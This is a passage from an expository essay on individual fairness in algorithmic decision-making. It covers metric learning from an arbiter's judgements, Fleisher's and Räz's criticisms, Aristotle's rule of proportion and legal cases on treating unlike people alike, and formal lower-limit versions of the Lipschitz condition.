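This doesn't risk violating the Lipschitz condition, but it can reduce the lender's profit. With the exact distances, the lender's best fair rule for Alma, Bruno and Clara made $100. If the lender has to give Alma and Clara the same chance of a loan, any chance of earning $300 from Alma comes with an equal chance of losing $400 on Clara. The lender's best choice is then to refuse all three.

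The lender can improve the estimates by repeating the procedure with a second representative, Alma, and keeping the larger of the two estimates for each pair. Neither estimate exceeds the true distance, so the larger one doesn't either. Eight of the ten distances are now exact, and adding Clara as a third representative would correct the other two. Ilvento measures this improvement by the share of pairs whose estimated distance is at least a given fraction of the true distance. With Bruno alone, the estimate is at least half the true distance for five of the ten pairs. With Bruno and Alma, it is for eight.

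For large populations, she proposes choosing representatives at random. An estimate based on one representative can understate the distance between two people by up to twice the representative's distance from the nearer person, so most people need a representative close by. In one of her illustrations, 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. Her formula calls for about 155 representatives to give 95% confidence that the guarantee holds. Sorting 1,000 people separately around each representative would take over a million triplet queries. She describes her guarantees as conservative and suggests strategies that need fewer queries, such as skipping candidates who are close to an existing representative.

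To handle applicants the arbiter has never seen, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from the arbiter's answers to predict whether a new person is within a given distance of each representative.

Olson and colleagues use no numerical queries and allow the arbiter to make mistakes. The Lipschitz condition depends on the scale of the distances, which perfect answers to triplet queries would not reveal because they stay the same if every distance doubles. Olson and colleagues assume that mistakes become more likely, according to a fixed formula, as the two distances being compared get closer, so the pattern of mistakes reveals the scale. But a scale based on how easily an arbiter can tell distances apart may not match how much difference in treatment is fair.

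In their tests, classifiers trained with the learned metric had scores on a measure of individual fairness that changed by less than 1% when the true metric replaced it. However, a computer simulated the arbiter and answered about half of all possible triplet queries, which is more than 800,000 answers for a population of 120.

### Reversing the arbiter's judgement

In the example, the arbiter considers Alma more similar to Bruno than to Clara. The submetric based on Bruno reverses this, placing Alma at distance 0 from Clara and 0.2 from Bruno. Adding Alma as a representative corrects that error, but Clara still appears closer to Elena (0.1) than to Bruno (0.2), even though the arbiter puts Clara and Elena 0.5 apart.

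Using the submetric based on Bruno, the lender could give Alma and Clara a 0.3 chance each and Bruno a 0.5 chance. These differences are all within the arbiter's distances, so the rule also satisfies individual fairness under the exact metric. Yet it treats the applicants with the highest and lowest credit scores alike and gives the one in between a higher chance.

Ilvento, who gives a similar example about tax rates, was uncomfortable that arbiters might disagree with a metric built from their own answers. She therefore asked whether the definition should also protect relative distances, even though no binary classifier can do this for three people who are all equally far apart.

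### Fleisher's objections

A submetric can only be as good as the judgements behind it. Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that these judgements may be biased, that making them already requires deciding what is fair, and that for some tasks no metric can represent them.

Averaging the judgments of a large panel of arbiters cancels out only random errors. If most members share an unconscious bias against a group, the average is biased too. For example, they might overstate the distance between equally creditworthy applicants from two groups, which would allow the lender to treat those applicants differently.

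Fleisher knew of no work on learning these metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento discusses it. She suggests asking arbiters whether a feature such as race should affect a particular judgement. If they say no, other arbiters answer the same query with the feature removed or changed. She doesn't consider this a complete solution, and she leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy. When arbiters disagree slightly, she suggests using the smaller distance, because underestimating is the safer error. Fleisher's remedy is to also check group measures such as statistical parity, which can reveal bias that only shows up across many decisions.

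To show that the metric depends on earlier moral judgements, Fleisher compares two universities. At one, an admissions system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its choices accurately predict success because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. It might regard a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400.

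Both systems can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, each with its own metric. Fleisher thinks the first is clearly worse, but the concept of similarity doesn't explain why. Someone must first decide which differences are fair to count, so defining fairness by similarity is circular.

One reply is that a metric can still gather many moral judgements, and people can then use the condition to identify decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher finds this promising but denies that it rescues individual fairness as a definition of fairness. His objection is weaker against the more modest claim that individual fairness is a useful check, since Dwork and colleagues always expected the metric to come from outside.

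The last objection is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for a charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, and its indecision seems reasonable.

Now suppose a metric measures how far each applicant is from an ideal student, Alice. Because the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire either before or after Claire's retake, Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire was before it, and also as far as Claire is after it. But Claire's application has improved, so she must be closer to Alice than before. No set of distances satisfies all three requirements.

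The argument assumes that being unable to choose between two people makes them equally distant from the ideal, but a similarity metric need not work that way. Dwork and colleagues say in a footnote that a metric over several attributes, unlike a credit score, cannot clearly be interpreted as a measure of quality. Even so, someone would have to decide how the difference between volunteering and winning prizes compares with a difference in test scores, and the committee has no answer.

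Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of people by similarity, but this would lose the size of the differences and put Claire level with her former self. A cruder solution is for the committee to use the smallest distance that any member finds reasonable, since understating a distance is safe. Some members would then think that the university treats Bridget and Claire too much alike.

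### Gerrymandering

Even an agreed metric leaves room for manipulation. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) uses "gerrymandering" to mean changing a system so that it still satisfies one measure of fairness but does worse on another. He shows that individual fairness can be gerrymandered by choosing a convenient metric or by adjusting the decisions under a fixed one.

Some metrics make the condition so weak that every classifier satisfies it. Suppose a lender's files are so detailed, perhaps with photographs or DNA sequences, that no two are the same, and the metric puts any two different files at distance 1. Every classifier then satisfies the condition, since no two treatments can be more than 1 apart. Less extreme metrics have a similar effect if they give a lot of weight to features that single people out. A public metric imposed from outside, as Dwork and colleagues envisaged,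 would make this harder for the lender to do.

It would not prevent the other kind of manipulation. The lender can take a classifier that satisfies the condition, reduce every chance between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and lower every chance above 0.5 by 0.1. No two people's chances end up further apart than before, so the new classifier also satisfies the condition. But if two groups start with the same average chance and the same share of members above 0.5, and one has more members between 0.4 and 0.5, that group's average drops further and the two averages are no longer equal.

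The lender can also change the order of applicants. Suppose it leaves chances up to 0.5 unchanged, subtracts those between 0.5 and 0.6 from 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4, and lowers everything above 0.6 by 0.2. Again, no two applicants' chances end up further apart, but an applicant who had a 0.6 chance is now behind one who had 0.5. Räz points out that a lender could use this to put weaker members of a group ahead of stronger ones and later cite their poor results, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy.

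These tricks target a group only if its scores are distributed differently from everyone else's, and they usually also harm some members of other groups. Reversing the order also makes predictions less accurate, and anyone who compares the old and new rankings can detect it. Merging nearby scores is harder to notice, and it can happen without bad intent, for instance when an organisation sorts people into equal-sized risk bands. Räz attributes part of the problem to the Lipschitz condition, which forbids increases in distance but allows decreases. He recommends that in some settings a definition of fairness also preserve other structure, such as the order of the scores.

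## The objection: treating different people alike can also be unfair

The Lipschitz condition lets a lender reduce the gap between any two applicants' chances, even to nothing. Some critics think that closing a gap can be as unfair as opening one. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fair treatment reflects the relevant differences between people.
2. A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and ignore those differences.
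3. A classifier can therefore satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still be unfair.

The second premise is a mathematical fact, since a constant classifier always satisfies individual fairness. Most of the disagreement is about how far the first premise, a moral claim, holds.

### Aristotle's rule of proportion

The moral claim that treating different people alike can be unfair is at least as old as Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle says that quarrels over the division of goods arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Binns notes that the principle behind individual fairness closely resembles the maxim "treat like cases alike", which people associate with Aristotle. But the Lipschitz condition deals only with equals who receive unequal shares.

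Aristotle's rule covers both treating equals alike and treating unequals differently, because it requires shares to be proportional to merit. A just division has at least four terms, two people and two shares. If the people's merits are *a* and *b* and their shares are *c* and *d*, then *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*.

Suppose two workers share $400 for a job on which one worked 30 hours and the other 10. If hours measure merit and pay must be proportional to merit, they should get $300 and $100. A split of $360 and $40 breaks this rule, and so does an equal split. A rule that only limited the gap to $200 would forbid the $360 and $40 split but allow the equal one. Because the total is fixed, the equal split gives the worker with fewer hours an extra $100 at the other's expense. This fits Aristotle's description of injustice, in which one person has too much of a good and another too little.

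The equation doesn't specify what counts as merit. Aristotle writes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit of some kind, but that democracies measure it by free birth, oligarchies by wealth, and others by noble birth or virtue. By the democratic standard, all free citizens have the same merit, so equal shares are proportionate. Anyone who objects to equal shares therefore has to show that the people differ by the right standard. The equation also needs an amount of merit for each person, which a similarity metric doesn't supply.

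### Discrimination by identical treatment

Some courts have accepted that a rule can discriminate by failing to distinguish between people. The leading European example is *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In 1983 a Greek military tribunal convicted Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing to wear the military uniform. He spent just over two years in prison. In 1988 he sat an examination for twelve posts as a chartered accountant and came second among sixty candidates, but the profession's board refused to appoint him because Greek law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime.

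The government argued that the rule was neutral because it applied to everybody, and that it would also have excluded an Orthodox or Catholic Christian who had committed a serious crime. Thlimmenos objected that the rule did not distinguish between people who had broken the law because of their religion and people who had broken it for other reasons. He did not object to having a rule against appointing criminals.

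The judges agreed with him unanimously. Until then, the court had found discrimination where a state treated people in analogous situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. It now added that a state also discriminates if, without such a justification, it fails to give different treatment to people in significantly different situations. Greece could exclude some offenders from accountancy, but refusing a uniform on religious grounds does not suggest that someone would be a dishonest accountant. Greece also could not defend the exclusion as a punishment, because Thlimmenos had already served his sentence. The law gave the board no choice, so the court blamed the state for passing it without suitable exceptions.

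The judgment supports the first premise, but it is less clear that the Lipschitz condition would miss this case. A sensible metric for accountancy would ignore a conviction that has no bearing on honesty, so it would place Thlimmenos at distance 0 from a candidate with the same examination result and no criminal record. That candidate could get a post and Thlimmenos could not, so the rule violates the condition. The court did not rely on this comparison because the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee access to a profession, and its ban on discrimination generally does not cover differences in treatment between convicted and unconvicted candidates.

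More generally, the condition can detect an unfair grouping if someone similar to the victim is treated much better. It can't detect the unfairness if the rule treats everyone equally badly, or if the only people treated better are far from the victim on the metric.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jenness v. Fortson* (1971) is often useful to critics of identical treatment, although it has less legal weight on this point. It concerned how candidates in Georgia got onto the ballot. If an organisation had won at least 20% of the vote at the last election for governor or president, its primary winner went straight onto the ballot. Other organisations and independent candidates needed signatures from 5% of eligible voters. Several candidates of the Georgia Socialist Workers Party and two voters complained that this was unequal.

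The court upheld the law. It reasoned that established parties and small ones have different needs, and that a small party would hardly benefit from having to build the county-by-county organisation that a primary requires. The court also called it a truism that treating different things as though they were exactly alike can sometimes be the "grossest discrimination". It cited *Williams v. Rhodes*, its 1968 decision against Ohio, which had required new parties to build elaborate party machinery and kept a party with more than 450,000 signatures off the ballot. But that was only a remark. The ruling in *Jenness* is that a state may distinguish between parties, and even in the Ohio case the court objected to the combined burden of several election laws.

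### A tax on the middle class

Ilvento imagines an unfair tax that the Lipschitz condition does allow. It treats the richest and poorest people alike and the middle class differently. Suppose the metric measures ability to pay and places a poor person at 0, a middle earner at 0.5 and a rich person at 1. Their tax rates, as fractions of the highest possible rate, are 0, 0.5 and 0. Such fractions always lie between 0 and 1, so they can replace the probability *p*.

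| Pair | Distance between the people | Difference in tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |
| Middle and rich | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |
| Poor and rich | 1 | 0 | passes |

Every pair satisfies the fairness condition, yet the two people furthest apart in ability to pay have the same tax rate. The tax also reverses the metric's comparisons. The poor person is closer to the middle earner than to the rich person in ability to pay, but closer to the rich person in tax rate.

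Unlike a constant classifier, this tax distinguishes between people, which makes the unfairness easier to locate. The middle earner can ask why someone with twice the means pays nothing. The Lipschitz condition allows this, because a middle earner and a rich person are far enough apart that their treatment may differ by 0.5 in either direction.

Ilvento takes the example to show that in many settings it may be just as important to treat dissimilar people dissimilarly as to treat similar people similarly. The example appeals to a strong intuition, since few people would defend such a tax. But the intuition is at least partly that people with greater means should pay more, which economists call vertical equity, and a rule that only required some difference between rich and poor would not guarantee this. If the poor person's rate rose to 0.1, all three pairs would still pass and the tax would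 no longer treat rich and poor alike, but it would be worse, because the poor would pay more than the rich.

### Universal Rejection and High Risk

Fleisher offers two more cases in which similar people receive similar treatment but the result is still unfair. In Universal Rejection, a system that advises a university on admissions recommends rejecting every application. Applicants who could have succeeded can reasonably complain. In High Risk, a system scores people by their risk of reoffending and gives similar people similar scores. Its creators then raise every score by the same large amount for no reason.

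Fleisher treats the two cases as examples of the same thing, an arbitrary change that applies equally to everyone and leaves everyone worse off. This is enough to show, as he intends, that similar treatment does not guarantee fairness. But the cases have different implications for anyone who wants to add a requirement to treat different people differently.

If three defendants have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and High Risk adds 0.3 to each, the new scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences between the scores are unchanged, so the system distinguishes between the defendants as well as before. It is unfair because the scores are too high. No rule about the gaps between scores can detect this, whether it sets an upper limit, a lower limit or both. Comparing the scores with how many people actually reoffend would detect it easily.

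In *Precedent and Fairness*, Perry (2023) defends the principle that fairness favours courts treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly. The principle also fits High Risk, which treats like cases alike but gets all of them wrong.

Universal Rejection does erase the differences between applicants, but it seems wrong mainly because of how badly it treats them, as in High Risk. If all the applicants were equally able and the university still rejected them all, there would be no differences to ignore. Yet the applicants would have the same grievance, because the university would have turned away people who could have succeeded and left its places empty. If the university instead had room for everyone and admitted everyone, it would ignore the differences between strong and weak applicants just as completely, but a strong applicant would lose much less, perhaps only some of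 the distinction of having got in.

A lottery for scarce places shows the objection more clearly. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 university places, half of them are much better qualified than the rest, and the university draws lots. Everyone has a chance of 0.5, so the Lipschitz condition holds. Because 100 places among 200 people always make an average chance of 0.5, a well-qualified applicant can't complain that the chances are too low overall, only that hers is no better than that of someone much less qualified. Hooker's objection to a lottery for a donated kidney is of this kind. In both lotteries, as in Aristotle's divisions, whatever one person gets is unavailable to another.

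### Equal votes, equal rights and precedent

Some of the most admired rules treat different people identically. Democracies give each adult citizen one vote, even though some citizens know far more about politics than others or have more at stake in the result. Courts give kind people and cruel people the same right to a fair trial. If fairness always required treating different people differently, these rules would be suspect.

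One defence of the premise is that the differences between people are irrelevant to the task. On this view, a vote recognises a person's standing as a citizen, and all citizens have the same standing, so the metric for voting sets the distance between any two of them at 0. Equal votes then follow from the premise, much as equal shares followed from free birth in Aristotle's democracies.

The other defence is that some of the differences are relevant but there are good reasons to ignore them. Political knowledge surely has some bearing on how well a person votes. But whoever tested voters' knowledge would gain a dangerous power over elections, and people with fewer votes might lose more than influence. On this defence, citizens are at different distances from one another but should still be treated equally.

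Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that deliberately ignoring differences is common. The drafters of the American Declaration of Independence knew that people differ in intelligence, industry and morals. He argues that by "all men are created equal" they meant that people should receive equal treatment despite these differences. A pass/fail course similarly gives the same grade to an excellent student and one who barely passed.

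Schauer's main subject is precedent, the practice of following earlier court decisions even when judges think them mistaken. Lawyers often justify it with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Schauer replies that a new case is rarely identical to an old one, so judges have to decide which differences to disregard, and some of the differences they disregard are relevant. In 1965, for example, Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives. Eight years later, in *Roe v. Wade*, he accepted that decision as a precedent and joined the majority in favour of a right to abortion. In Schauer's reading, Stewart placed abortion in the same category as contraception although the two plainly differ. Reasoning this way makes court decisions more stable, predictable and coherent, and leaves individual judges less room to follow their own views.

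These benefits go to the legal system and everyone who relies on it, but they do not show that a person whose case differs in a relevant way was treated fairly. She may have a legitimate complaint, even if the value of a stable law outweighs it. The same can be true of a strong student in a pass/fail course. Schauer's examples are therefore good evidence that decision-makers need not always act on relevant differences, but weaker evidence that fairness gives them no reason to.

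The European court already allowed for this in *Thlimmenos*. It held that a state discriminates by failing to treat people differently only if their situations differ significantly and the state has no objective and reasonable justification. With the same two qualifications, the first premise is compatible with equal votes, pass/fail grades and precedent. But the qualified premise is harder to turn into a formula, because we can't tell from the distances and treatments alone whether a justification exists.

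### Whether the maxim has any content

A different criticism is that neither half of Aristotle's principle gives practical guidance, because any two people are alike in some ways and unlike in others. Schauer therefore calls the maxim about like cases largely a useless tautology unless someone supplies a standard of likeness. He cites a long line of scholars who have made this point, including Peter Westen in his 1982 article *The Empty Idea of Equality*.

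Individual fairness can answer this simple form of the charge, because its similarity metric sets a standard for how alike two people are. Once the metric puts Alma at a distance of 0.4 from Clara, "treat like people alike" has a definite meaning, and "treat unlike people unalike" can have one too. Both rules then depend on the moral judgements behind the metric, including any mistakes in them.

A subtler version of the charge is that a good enough standard makes the maxim redundant. If there are sound reasons to give Alma a 0.6 chance of a loan and Clara a 0.2 chance, a lender who follows those reasons will produce the 0.4 difference without needing the maxim.

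In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) uses this thought to find out when the maxim affects judicial decisions. Where reasons settle both cases, the results match without the maxim, so it matters only where reasons leave a choice open. This can happen when any figure within a range would be acceptable, when a judge must choose between values with no common measure, or when a word such as "dishonest" has no sharp boundary.

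His first example is an armed robber for whom any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be appropriate. One court gives him 10 years, and a second court then tries a robber whose case is the same in every relevant respect. If the maxim has force of its own, the second court must also give 10 years, although 8 or 12 would have been just as suitable if its case had come first.

Marmor considers two arguments for matching the sentence, and finds both limited:

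- **The appearance of justice.** A robber who gets 12 years may suspect prejudice if another got 10, and uniform sentences would reassure him. But published reasons and a right of appeal may reassure him better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases.
- **Predictability.** People who have relied on earlier decisions may deserve protection. This is a good argument for taxes, since people need to plan, but the law has no interest in helping robbers calculate the price of a robbery. Elsewhere, predictable decisions are also rigid ones. When courts face a choice between economic efficiency and environmental protection, for instance, different decisions can reveal which policy works better or suit populations with different preferences.

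He concludes that the maxim has no general answer to whether courts should treat like cases alike.

Marmor writes only about like cases, but his method also works for unlike ones. Suppose the second robbery was slightly worse, so its appropriate range is 9 to 13 years. If the first robber gets 12 years and the second gets 9, each sentence is appropriate by itself. Yet the man who committed the lesser crime spends three more years in prison, which seems unfair. This complaint depends on comparing the two cases, so a principle about unlike cases would add something here. If both robbers get 10 years, the complaint is much weaker. Marmor might dismiss it in both versions, because he thinks fairness is not a concern as long as sentences stay well within the permissible range.

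In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) reject the charge that the like-cases maxim is empty. They express the maxim mathematically and show that it directly implies both Aristotle's rule of proportion and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which asks judges to keep the law coherent. But the maxim also settles far more cases than people would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. Johnson and Jordan are therefore unsure what place it should have in political philosophy or law.

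The example of the two workers suggests how treating like cases alike can lead to proportional pay. Suppose that one person who works 30 hours counts as like three people who each work 10. Treating like cases alike then means paying the one as much as the three together, which rules out equal pay for the two workers. This argument depends on the judgement that one long shift is like three short ones. Someone who thinks that each worker has the same claim, however long they worked, would reject that judgement.

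*Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, a draft by Johnson (2018), called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" as a theoretical principle, but the verdict has since softened. The version Fleisher discusses measures the likeness of cases with a distance metric, so it forbids a minimum driving age for the same reason that the Lipschitz condition forbids a credit score cutoff. Versions without a metric avoid this result but are too weak to promote justice.

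These results are a reason for caution about replacing the Lipschitz condition with an exact match between distance and treatment. Alma and Clara are 0.4 apart, with Bruno halfway between them. Under an exact rule, a lender who gave Alma a 0.6 chance and Clara 0.2 would have to give Bruno 0.4, whatever it knew about the costs of lending to him. The objection to the Lipschitz condition needs only the weaker claim that a large relevant difference should normally make some difference to how people fare.

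### A necessary condition, with the distinctions left to the decision-maker

Defenders of the original definition can accept the argument's conclusion but deny that it is a criticism. A necessary condition for fairness rules out some unfair classifiers, but it need not rule out all of them. Fleisher himself thinks that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition, and he notes that philosophers have long held this view of like-cases principles in general. If the Lipschitz condition is one requirement among several, Universal Rejection and the tax on the middle class show only that the other requirements are needed too.

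This reply makes the principle less ambitious. Dwork and colleagues wrote that it would "capture fairness", which suggests they meant it to be more than one requirement among several. The reply also leaves open which other requirement would deal with the cases. Statistical parity would not, because a university that rejects everyone satisfies it by rejecting every group at the same rate.

The second part of the defence is that the decision-maker's loss function already gives it a self-interested reason to treat different people differently, as the lender's did with Alma and Clara. On this view, fairness only needs to set an upper limit on differences in treatment.

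This is a good argument in ordinary lending, even when the lender has little to gain. Suppose the lender expects to profit only from Alma, and the metric places her at least slightly apart from every other applicant. Refusing everyone is then never the lender's best rule. It could satisfy the condition and expect a profit by giving Alma a chance of a loan equal to her distance from the nearest other applicant, and everyone else no chance.

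The argument fails when distinguishing between people costs more than it earns. The lender's best fair rule for Alma, Bruno and Clara had an expected profit of $100. If assessing each file costs $40, assessing all three costs $120, and the lender does better to refuse all three without reading their files. The blanket exclusion in Greece also saved work, since the board was not allowed to ask why a candidate had a conviction and so did not have to find out. With sixty candidates for twelve posts, it could easily replace anyone it excluded. The government told the court that the ban had to be absolute, with no distinctions between cases.

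Other decision-makers have no stake in who gets what. An agency might be funded for filling 100 places on a training course, whether or not the participants benefit. A lottery would satisfy the Lipschitz condition and fill the course without any judgement about the applicants. The agency's loss is the same whoever wins, so minimising it does not favour the applicants with the greatest need.

Interests can also pull in the wrong direction. Take a government that cares only about its popularity. It gains one point of support for taxing the middle earner at the full rate and loses one point for taxing either the poor or the rich person at the full rate, with lower rates counting in proportion. If the three tax rates are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, from poorest to richest, it wants to make

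*t*₂ − *t*₁ − *t*₃

as large as possible. Under the Lipschitz condition, the best choice is 0, 0.5 and 0, which is the unfair tax from Ilvento's example. Raising the middle rate any further would force the government to raise both of the others by the same amount, and it would lose twice as much support as it gained. The loss function has supplied a distinction, but the wrong one.

Relying on self-interest also fits badly with having an outsider set the metric, because it leaves the organisation whose good faith was in doubt to decide whether to treat different people differently. A regulator could impose a loss function as well, with a penalty for ignoring applicants' needs or qualifications. But it would then have to decide which differences should count and how much, so it would still be requiring organisations to treat different people differently.

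A defender still has one strong reason to leave such a demand out of the general definition. One vote per citizen, a pass/fail course and a benefits office that neglects to read its files can all give identical treatment to people at different distances from one another, and an automatic minimum difference would forbid all three. The judges in *Thlimmenos* could tell a justified uniform rule from an unjustified one because they asked the Greek government for its reasons. A classifier's probabilities come with no reasons, so someone has to decide for each task whether people are entitled to have the differences recorded by the metric taken into account.

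## Exact forms of the requirement to treat different people differently

An automatic minimum difference in treatment is only one way to write the demand as a formula. Ilvento raised the question in the closing discussion of her paper, but called the extension "not entirely straightforward" and gave no formula. She mentioned treating dissimilar people dissimilarly, which concerns how large the differences in treatment are, and the separate demand of keeping relative distances, which concerns only how those differences compare with one another.

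### Four formulas

At least four formulas fit what she wrote. The table gives an example of each for Alma, Bruno and Dario. The distance between Alma and Bruno is 0.2, between Bruno and Dario 0.1, and between Alma and Dario 0.3.

| Form | Requirement | Chances that satisfy it (Alma, Bruno, Dario) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | *D*(*Mx*, *My*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Two-sided condition | *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, with a fixed fraction *c* (here 0.5) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
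| Equal ratios | *D*(*Mx*, *My*) = *s* × *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, with the same positive number *s* (here 0.1) | 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 |
| Same order | *D*(*Ma*, *Mb*) < *D*(*Ma*, *Mc*) whenever the arbiter judges *a* closer to *b* than to *c*, and equal when the arbiter sees a tie | 0.9, 0.41, 0.4 |

The same-order form uses only the arbiter's answers to triplet queries. Asking each query both ways round reveals the ties.

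Exact distances imply the other three forms. Equal ratios imply the same order, and also the two-sided condition if *s* lies between *c* and 1. Neither the two-sided condition nor the same order implies the other. The chances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 satisfy the two-sided condition but not the same order, because they put Bruno midway between Alma and Dario, although the arbiter considers him closer to Dario. The two-sided condition does preserve the order of two distances when one is more than 1/*c* times the other. If *c* is 0.5, a pair more than twice as far apart as another pair must receive a larger difference in treatment.

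Requiring equal ratios or the same order doesn't guarantee the Lipschitz condition. For example, the chances 0.9 and 0.41 keep the arbiter's order, but they differ by 0.49 for two people who are only 0.2 apart. Both forms therefore need the original upper limit as well, and from here on they include it.

### Versions in print

Eva calls the requirement that *D* be at least *d* the inverse Lipschitz condition. Together with the original condition, it gives the exact-distances form, which he calls the strong Lipschitz condition. He thinks the lower limit is as well motivated as the upper one, but he prefers the corresponding rules for groups to both.

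*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes a looser requirement for systems that transform people's records before using them, as a lender might do to remove traces of race. The distance between any two transformed records must stay within a small number ε of the original distance. With an ε of 0.05, applicants who were 0.4 apart remain at least 0.35 apart. The requirement applies only to the records, so a lender could meet it and still refuse every applicant.

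Work on estimating the metric also uses upper and lower limits. Dwork and colleagues ask how many questions experts would have to answer to produce an estimate within a factor *C* of the true distance in either direction. If *C* is 2, the estimate for a true distance of 0.2 must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Mathematicians call such a pair of limits bi-Lipschitz, and the two-sided condition applies the same idea to how people are treated.

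Ilvento's measure of a submetric's quality requires the submetric to preserve a given fraction of the true distance only for a certain share of pairs. A two-sided condition could be weakened in the same way, by exempting some pairs from the lower limit, but the exempted pairs might all involve the same minority. Ilvento has a similar worry about submetrics, because a few large errors are hard for an adversary to exploit unless they are concentrated on one small group.

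The comparisons and costs worked out below are the author's own derivations, except those credited to a source.

### Which unfair rules the four forms exclude

Ilvento's tax, which has rates of 0 for the poor person, 0.5 for the middle earner and 0 for the rich person, violates all four forms. The poor and rich people are 1 apart but pay the same rate, which violates exact distances and the two-sided condition. The ratio of the difference in rates to distance is 1 for the poor person and the middle earner but 0 for the poor and rich people, so equal ratios fail too. The tax also violates the same-order form, because the poor person is closer to the middle earner than to the rich person but is taxed the same as the rich person and differently from the middle earner.

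For the same reasons, all four formulas rule out a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same percentage. Räz gives this result some support, arguing that a flat rate in effect favours the rich because a fixed percentage of a large income matters less to its owner than the same percentage of a small one. But many people consider a flat tax fair, and once the metric measures ability to pay, any of these formulas would imply that they are wrong.

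Universal Rejection violates exact distances, equal ratios and the two-sided condition whenever any two applicants differ. It violates the same-order form only if some applicant is closer to one fellow applicant than to another. That form doesn't constrain a pair of applicants by themselves, and it allows a university to reject everyone if all the applicants are equally far apart.

A university can also come very close to rejecting everyone without breaking the weaker forms. Räz points out that multiplying every score by the same fraction preserves the Lipschitz condition, and that repeating this endlessly leads to a constant classifier. Suppose Alma, Bruno and Clara start with chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If the university halves these ten times, Alma's chance falls to about 0.0004 and Bruno's to about 0.0002. Each halving preserves the ratios and the order. The two-sided condition with *c*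 at 0.5 would have allowed only the first halving, and a requirement to match distances exactly would have allowed none.

| Rule | Exact distances | Two-sided condition (*c* = 0.5) | Equal ratios | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates of 0, 0.5 and 0 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Universal Rejection | fails | fails | fails | usually fails |
| Chances halved ten times | fails | fails | passes | passes |
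| High Risk | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Tax rates of 1, 0.5 and 0 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

High Risk shifts every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores stay the same and it passes every test that the original scores passed. Räz notes that the only other kind of change that preserves every distance on a line is a reflection, which reverses the order of the points. A reflection turns a tax that rises with income into one that charges the poor person the top rate, the middle earner half of it and the rich person nothing. These rates are exactly as far apart as the three people, so they satisfy even the strictest of the four forms, and excluding them requires a rule about who should pay more.

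Whether a definition of individual fairness should detect High Risk is debatable. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness should be defined by comparisons, and that any violation should leave finite evidence. The four forms fit that description well. Two people are enough to prove a violation of exact distances or the two-sided condition, and three are enough for equal ratios or the same order. High Risk leaves no such evidence, because no defendant can point to another whom the system treated better than the metric allows.

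Raising every score by the same amount may still harm defendants. If a court detains everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, raising scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 by 0.3 increases the number detained from one to two. If the court also raised its threshold by 0.3, its decisions would not change, as Räz observes about shifts in general.

High Risk does violate one of Eva's rules for groups, ratio base rate tracking, which requires the ratio of two groups' average scores to equal the ratio of their base rates. If 18% of one group and 10% of another reoffend, the ratio of the averages must be 1.8. Adding 30 percentage points to accurate averages of 18% and 10% makes them 48% and 40%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The increase violates the rule because the ratio depends on the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. But halving every score doesn't violate the rule, because the ratio stays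 the same.

With exact distances, a lender deciding between a loan and a refusal for Alma, Bruno and Clara can choose only the general level of their chances and the direction of the differences between them. Räz describes an ideal, which he calls Leibniz fairness, that would fix those as well. Somebody works out the fairest distribution over outcomes for each person, taking into account everything that matters about individuals and groups. Manipulation is impossible because there is nothing left to choose. Räz doesn't offer this as a practical test, and a single new applicant might change what everyone else should receive.

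### What a lower limit costs

For Alma, Bruno and Clara, the exact form doesn't reduce the lender's profit. The lender's most profitable rule under the Lipschitz condition gave them chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the differences between these chances already match the distances between the three people. In general, though, a lower limit removes several properties that make the original condition easy to use. In the examples below, *c* is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

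The loss of the constant classifier matters even to a lender that would never want to use one. Under the Lipschitz condition it guarantees that some rule always passes. With a lower limit, there may be no rule that does. If a metric puts two applicants 3 apart, their chances must differ by at least 1.5, which is impossible. Scaling the metric so that no distance exceeds 1 prevents this conflict, but others remain. Alma and Clara are 0.4 apart, and Dario is 0.3 from each of them. Suppose the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, and *c* is 0.8. Alma's and Clara's chances must then be between 0.32 and 0.4 apart, and Dario's must be between 0.24 and 0.3 from each:

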